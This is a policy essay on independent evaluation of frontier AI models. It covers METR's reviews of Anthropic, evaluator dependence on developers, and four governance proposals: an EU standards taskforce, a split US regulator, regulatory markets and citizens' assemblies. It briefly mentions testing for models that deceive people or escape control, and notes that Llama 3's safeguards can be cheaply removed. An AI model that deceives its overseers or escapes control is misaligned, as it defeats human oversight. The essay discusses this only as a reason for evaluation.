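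There is also evidence that evaluators will criticize a company that gives them access. From August to October 2026, METR studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's public risk report understated this. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published this shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been expensive.

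METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment's reasoning. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access affects reassuring reports more than alarming ones. If 20% of a group of models are dangerous and an unbiased test is right 95% of the time, a model that receives a reassuring report has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluator softens its reports to keep its access, and so reassures the public about half of the dangerous models, that chance rises to about 12%. The chance that a model is dangerous after an alarming report falls from 83% to 71%. A regulator who blocks any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous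 should then block even the models that the softened reports clear.

Nobody knows how much evaluators soften their findings. METR carried out 12 of its 15 listed evaluations in partnership with developers, and the other three were all of Chinese open-weight models. Comparing the two groups doesn't help, because any differences could come from the models instead of METR's relationships with developers. A better check would be to have a group with no ties to the developer repeat the same tests once the model is public.

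In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that smaller evaluators may depend on developers for money. Neutral funding would reduce that dependence, but it would not give evaluators access to unreleased models.

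### Who decides what to test

An evaluator who is not afraid of developers can still test for the wrong things. The first four groups inside OpenAI are assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they are looking for models that deceive people or escape control. Those dangers affect everyone, but nobody elected the evaluators to decide that these dangers matter more than discrimination or lost wages. Developers also have a large say in what is tested, because they decide whom to admit and for what purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, regards outside assessments as a way to confirm and supplement the work of companies' internal teams.

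Technical nonprofits have different agendas. Transluce, for example, also studies child safety and has tested how models respond to people with mental health problems. Other groups have started with the people affected by a particular harm, and have often worked without a developer's permission.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, was still wrong about darker-skinned women 31% of the time. The difference between Amazon and the other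 three companies is unusually good evidence that the public test led those companies to improve their systems.

Other researchers have tested for language harms. *IrokoBench* (2024) tested models on questions that people had translated into 17 African languages. Its team included members of Masakhane, a network that works on African languages. Models did much worse in these languages than in English.

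Labour groups have sometimes had a legal right to the data they needed. The British nonprofit Worker Info Exchange helped Uber drivers claim their records under data protection law, and researchers at Oxford used them to study 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. In 2025 the researchers reported that many drivers earned less per hour after Uber began setting their pay with a more variable algorithm. Uber disputed the findings, but it could not refuse the drivers their own data. That right does not let people test the model behind a decision, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system may not even know which developer's model it used.

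## Proposals for combining public participation with technical expertise

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves how much danger from their models is acceptable. In an interview that Austin quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI's framework 0% on asking the public or regulators what risk they would accept. Outsiders who propose limits often consult only people they have invited. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, drew on two workshops with academics, companies, civil society and officials.

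Four proposals would broaden participation in these decisions: a European taskforce of technical experts, an American body with three separate functions, a market of licensed private regulators, and panels of randomly selected citizens.

### A European taskforce on evaluation standards

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a group of independent researchers to write and update the EU's standards for testing general-purpose models. They wanted tests to have four qualities:

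- Internal validity: the result reflects the model, not an accident of how the tester worded the questions.
- External validity: the result also holds outside the test.
- Reproducibility: repeating the test with the same data, code and settings gives a consistent result.
- Portability: other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

A test can have the first quality without the second. Meta checked whether Llama 3 would refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so the refusals were weak evidence about the danger of releasing it.

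The taskforce proposed by Paskov and colleagues would be made up of technical experts from universities, civil society, auditing organisations and government. Company experts could join only if the taskforce belonged to the AI Act's Advisory Forum rather than its scientific panel. Paskov and colleagues want salaries high enough to compete for scarce talent, but don't say who would pay.

The taskforce would update the standards about once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of tests before and after a model's release. Providers would promise to give it detailed records, versions of their models without safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune those models. Some of this work could take place in secure rooms on a company's premises to protect trade secrets.

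Paskov and colleagues warn that such a body could become slow and bureaucratic or fail to recruit good people. It could also do harm if extra paperwork drove new evaluators away, or if the existence of official standards persuaded people that the risks were under control.

Another problem, which they don't discuss, is that civil society's seats on the taskforce would go to technical experts. The taskforce would help keep the EU's list of systemic risks up to date, and what belongs on that list is partly a political question, as the dispute over discrimination in the code of practice showed. A trade union that knows a lot about workplaces but little about model testing could send in its views but not hold a seat.

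The scientific panel and the AI Office now do parts of this work, but the EU has apparently not created a single body like the one proposed. The overlap isn't evidence that the proposal had any influence, because the AI Act had already given the panel its tasks when Paskov and colleagues wrote it. The Signatory Taskforce, despite its similar name, consists of companies, not independent researchers.

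### Three separate functions

In July 2026, soon after Demis Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, three former officials and policy experts published an alternative way to organise it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, identify five questions that the plan left unresolved:

- Independence: can a body judge the companies that pay for it? Credit-rating agencies lost public trust in 2008 partly because the issuers of the bonds they rated were paying them.
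- National security: how can the body protect itself and its findings? With early access to every developer's models, it would be a prime target for spies.
- Legitimacy: why would allied governments accept an American body funded by industry, or the public trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality?
- Access and talent: what can the body do if companies choose what it sees and employ most of the people who can test it?
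- Measurement: how much can a certificate mean when the science is unsettled and models change after the test?

Nguyen and colleagues' main proposal is to separate three jobs that Hassabis's plan combines. One organisation would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association that maintains AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. One suggested pairing is a body like RAND, which can handle classified research, and one like the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

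Companies would commit money and model access for several years in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally. Public interest organisations and allied governments would have reserved seats, and assessments of effects on rights would have protected funding. Evaluation would become a profession with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that talented people stay.

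The design goes further than adding public members to a board. Public members slightly outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but a representative of a place that depends on an industry may share that industry's interests, as Duffy pointed out in a *Lawfare Daily* discussion of the plan (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Neutral funding for the specifications would remove one source of pressure that a public majority on the board leaves in place.

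Neutral funding is hard to find. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) points out that government bodies are politically fragile, university centres depend on university politics, and industry-funded bodies tend towards consensus. It proposes an endowment for AI governance research that the donor can't take back. A specification body with a budget of $20 million a year would need $500 million at the start if it could safely spend 4% of its endowment annually. The endowment would make the body independent of companies and changes of government, but also of the public, unless somebody accountable appointed its trustees.

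Company money could also influence evaluations through the shared tools. If companies fund excellent software for testing cyberattacks but nothing comparable for testing workplace surveillance, evaluators on a fixed budget will run more cyberattack tests, even though no company has influenced the specification.

The proposal also leaves open who could block a release and who would sit on the specification body. It has had little visible effect so far. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards using funding from AI companies, the arrangement Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

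### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government set the goals of AI regulation and private organisations do the regulating, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve.

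In the regulatory markets model, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and requires each developer to hire one. The regulators write requirements, monitor the developers that hire them and can penalise them. They charge fees and compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits their results and can suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient.

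Hadfield and Clark describe a market for *red-teaming* frontier models, meaning testing in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence to test for biological weapons risks, a company might have to show that its testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to the best available attacks. An appointed group of experts would decide what "high confidence" means and raise or refine the requirement as methods improve.

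Licensing competing companies to test AI models could produce better tests, because a company that invented a cheaper or more reliable test would win customers. A civil society group could apply for a licence, or campaign over the outcomes without having to understand every test.

Auditing results works best for frequent harms. If one regulator's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, the government will soon notice. Rare catastrophes are harder to judge this way. Suppose the developers under one regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under another have a 0.1% chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 90% and 99%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore give the government very little evidence of which regulator was ten times safer.

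The government would have to judge the regulators by the tests they use instead of the outcomes they achieve, as in Hadfield and Clark's example. That gives much of the decision back to experts, including part of the judgement about acceptable risk.

The market might also be too small. If there were six frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two customers, and losing one would cost it half its income. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition needs enough customers and suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market. They also want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, but this makes it easier for a developer to punish a strict regulator.

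### Panels chosen by lot

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, says organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. An assembly on frontier AI could advise on how much risk is acceptable, while experts design and run the tests.

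*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a sensible division of work. Assemblies are well suited to judging acceptable risk in advance and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a model malfunction, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information, but they can agree beforehand on what officials may do in an emergency.

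Members of a panel wouldn't represent organisations, so a rights group couldn't send its best advocate to sit on one. The group could give evidence, help choose the other witnesses and check the briefing material. No single nonprofit would have to speak for a divided field, but the panel would lack the persistence of an organisation that follows a subject for years.

#### Trials in 2025 and 2026

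EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the procedure of a Swiss trial in unusual detail. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. A weighted draw picked 40 of them, balancing age, sex, education and political views. The draw corrected some of the bias among the volunteers, who more often had degrees, but it couldn't correct for an unusual interest in AI.

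The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. Members heard from experts and two national politicians, chose five issues, and wrote and voted on 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Members were free to choose any subject, and one of their five issues was work, which most tests of frontier models leave out.

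Members rated the organisers highly for neutrality, and on average they finished with a more favourable view of AI, perhaps because they had learned more about it. But an AI research centre organised and partly funded the assembly, and one of the centre's professors gave the introductory lecture, so a critic could reasonably ask for a more independent host. The final report calls the proposals a basis for further debate and mentions no commitment by any authority to act on them.

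The local government of Snohomish County, Washington, asked for advice on how it should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Because the county controls its own use of AI, it can carry out much of the advice without persuading anyone else, and residents can check whether it does.

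Other trials have dealt more directly with risk. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages, which means deciding who goes without power. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute reports that members of a Stanford forum on AI agents favoured low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as privacy protection and user control. Conditional answers like these are more useful to a regulator than a single figure for acceptable risk.

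The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on Colorado's AI law with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which makes it easier to tell whether the discussion changed people's opinions or they were shifting anyway.

These trials dealt with everyday and public uses of AI, not with the level of danger at which a government should block a frontier model. They show that ordinary people can produce usable recommendations on complicated subjects in a few days. They are weaker evidence that people can make good judgements about very small chances of enormous harm, which most people find hard to think about.

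Small panels also can't settle close questions. If the public would split evenly after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 40 would still have at least 24 members on a given side about 13% of the time. A government should pay more attention to a panel's reasons than to a narrow vote.

#### Who calls the panel

Companies have run public consultations too. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Such consultations are voluntary, however, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles that its staff had written with a few outside experts and no comparable public input.

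Some campaigners therefore want permanent citizens' assemblies outside companies' control. A report described in Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom, and the Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to become part of international governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a global assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They point out that evaluators who judge a company by its own risk limits can't reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government.

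### Raising a threshold to 10²⁶

Suppose companies ask for the compute threshold to rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and 40 models fall between the two. The extra duties cost €5 million a year for each model, or €200 million in total. Tests of whether the models help with weapons and cyberattacks show that four of the 40 are dangerous. Keeping the lower threshold therefore costs €50 million a year for each dangerous model it covers.

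The proposals don't work through this decision, so parts of the table are inferences from how each design divides the work.

| | EU taskforce | Three functions | Regulatory markets | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames the question | European Commission | Specification body | Government | The authority that calls the panel |
| Supplies the data | Providers, with taskforce audits | Independent evaluators | Private regulators, with government audits | Evaluators and other experts |
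| Judges acceptable risk | Commission, guided by the taskforce's list of risks | Specification body | Government, with experts filling in details | The panel |
| Decides | Commission, unless the Parliament or the member governments object | Specification body, or a government supervisor | Government | The authority that called the panel |
| Hears appeals | EU courts | The supervisor, if there is one, then courts | Courts | Courts, though a later panel could review the decision |

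The taskforce could check whether four is the right number, and whether the tests would have found more dangerous models if evaluators had tried harder. It would have no special authority to say whether €50 million is too much to pay. The Commission would still decide that, with better evidence.

The three-function design assigns the question to the specification body. That body's neutral funding would remove the financial reason to favour companies, but it wouldn't give the members a public mandate. The experts in the OECD's survey preferred mixed panels to governments or companies acting alone. The reserved seats could provide a similar mix if they came with votes.

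In a regulatory market, the threshold would determine which developers have to hire a private regulator. Raising it could take 40 models out of that market, so the regulators would have a financial reason to report that these models were dangerous. The government would need evidence from somebody who doesn't sell regulatory services.

A panel could directly discuss whether the protection is worth the money. Members would want to know who pays the €200 million, who would be harmed, and what the four models can do that older ones can't. But if the authority asks only whether to raise the threshold, the panel can't recommend keeping it at 10²⁵ and reducing the duties for models that pass an initial test, so members should be free to change the question. The authority should also promise in advance to publish its reasons if it rejects their answer.

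Appeals are a weakness in all four designs. A company that has to pay for extra testing can usually show a court how the decision affects it, but someone who might be harmed by an untested model usually can't. A simple remedy would be to let any group request a new review when it has new evidence, and to require a public answer.

### Choosing what to measure

All four designs assume, to some extent, that one group can decide what matters while another measures it. This division works well when everyone agrees on the harm. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steamboat boilers, which sometimes exploded and killed passengers. In 1836 a private institute published standards for building safer ones, and no public debate was needed to identify the harm.

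Discrimination is much harder to define. Hadfield and Clark criticise an ISO report on bias in AI for treating bias as something engineers can define with statistical measures. Courts and regulators consider intentions, justifications and previous cases. Even if the calculation is accurate, an engineer who chooses one measure rejects some people's idea of fairness.

Exact numbers can obscure political choices, as in a Chinese standard for generative AI. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone can check the percentages, but deciding which questions belong in each set is a political choice, made under Chinese law that requires these services to uphold "core socialist values".

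The same thing can happen in the threshold decision. Suppose the evaluators also test the 40 models for manipulation and unlawful discrimination, and find 16 more that they consider dangerous. The lower threshold would then catch 20 dangerous models at a cost of €10 million each. A panel that rejected it at €50 million might accept it at €10 million. Since the models and the panel's values are the same in both cases, whoever chose the tests may have decided the result before the panel met.

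The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Evaluators could follow Jeffrey's advice by telling a panel, for example, that a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, instead of calling it safe or unsafe.

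Someone still has to decide when the estimate is good enough to report. Another month of testing might raise the estimate from 3% to 8%. Whether to keep testing depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be, so the panel has an interest in that decision too.

People also tend to assume that what evaluators can measure is all there is to safety. Elham Tabassi told Klonick and colleagues that when a certifier announces that a model has passed, the public takes this to mean the model is safe. Tabassi compared evaluating AI to measuring something that keeps changing with a ruler that is still being built.

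Once people have agreed to test for a particular harm, how well a test detects it is a technical question that a vote can't settle. Experts also need to explain which tests are possible, or a public panel may ask for one that nobody can build.

A panel of 40 randomly chosen people and the technical evaluators should meet more than once. The panel could choose from a broad list of harms before the evaluators design anything, and the evaluators could return with proposed tests and explain what each would miss. After seeing the results, the panel would judge the remaining risk. Unions, consumer groups and people affected by AI should be able to add harms to the original list, because the panel may include nobody who has lost work to an algorithm.

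### Cost, speed and secrecy

Taxpayers would probably pay for the European taskforce, while developers would pay for regulatory markets and pass on some of the cost to their customers. An endowment needs a large sum upfront. Panels are small, but organisers still have to recruit members, pay expenses, prepare balanced evidence and find experts willing to explain it. Huang and Siddarth (2023) suggested in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that several funders could jointly support organisations that monitor and audit AI. This would spread the cost and make it harder for one donor to control the work.

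A panel can't assess every new model. The Swiss assembly took only four days, but invitations went out well before it started, and the final report appeared about three months after it ended. This process is too slow to assess a model due for release next week, but fast enough to set a threshold that may stay in force for years. A panel could set general limits every year or two and let evaluators apply them to each model.

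To save time, Landemore suggests that companies' chatbots first ask people around the world what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would correct it later. The first stage would depend on the same companies whose power it was meant to limit, and Landemore acknowledges that models can have unusual values and flatten differences between cultures. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in this way. It finds that parts of the approach work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably elsewhere. For a decision about AI companies, it would be safer to let software translate and organise comments and have people check the summaries against the originals.

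Secrecy causes different problems in each design. The taskforce's secure rooms would protect a model but prevent outsiders from repeating the tests. A regulatory market would give several private regulators access to valuable models, and a regulator that developed a new test would have a commercial reason to hide it from competitors. Nguyen and colleagues offer the most detailed solution. They would publish ratings, give confidential findings to the developer, and classify details of dangerous abilities. They want these categories fixed before anything is classified, because national security secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits.

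To judge the risk that a model will help people make a weapon, a citizens' panel needs to know roughly how much the model helps, how many people could use that help, and how sure the evaluators are, but not how to make the weapon. Whoever writes the public summary can make the danger sound remote or urgent, so the panel could ask two experts with security clearance and opposing views to read the classified results and say publicly whether the summary is fair.
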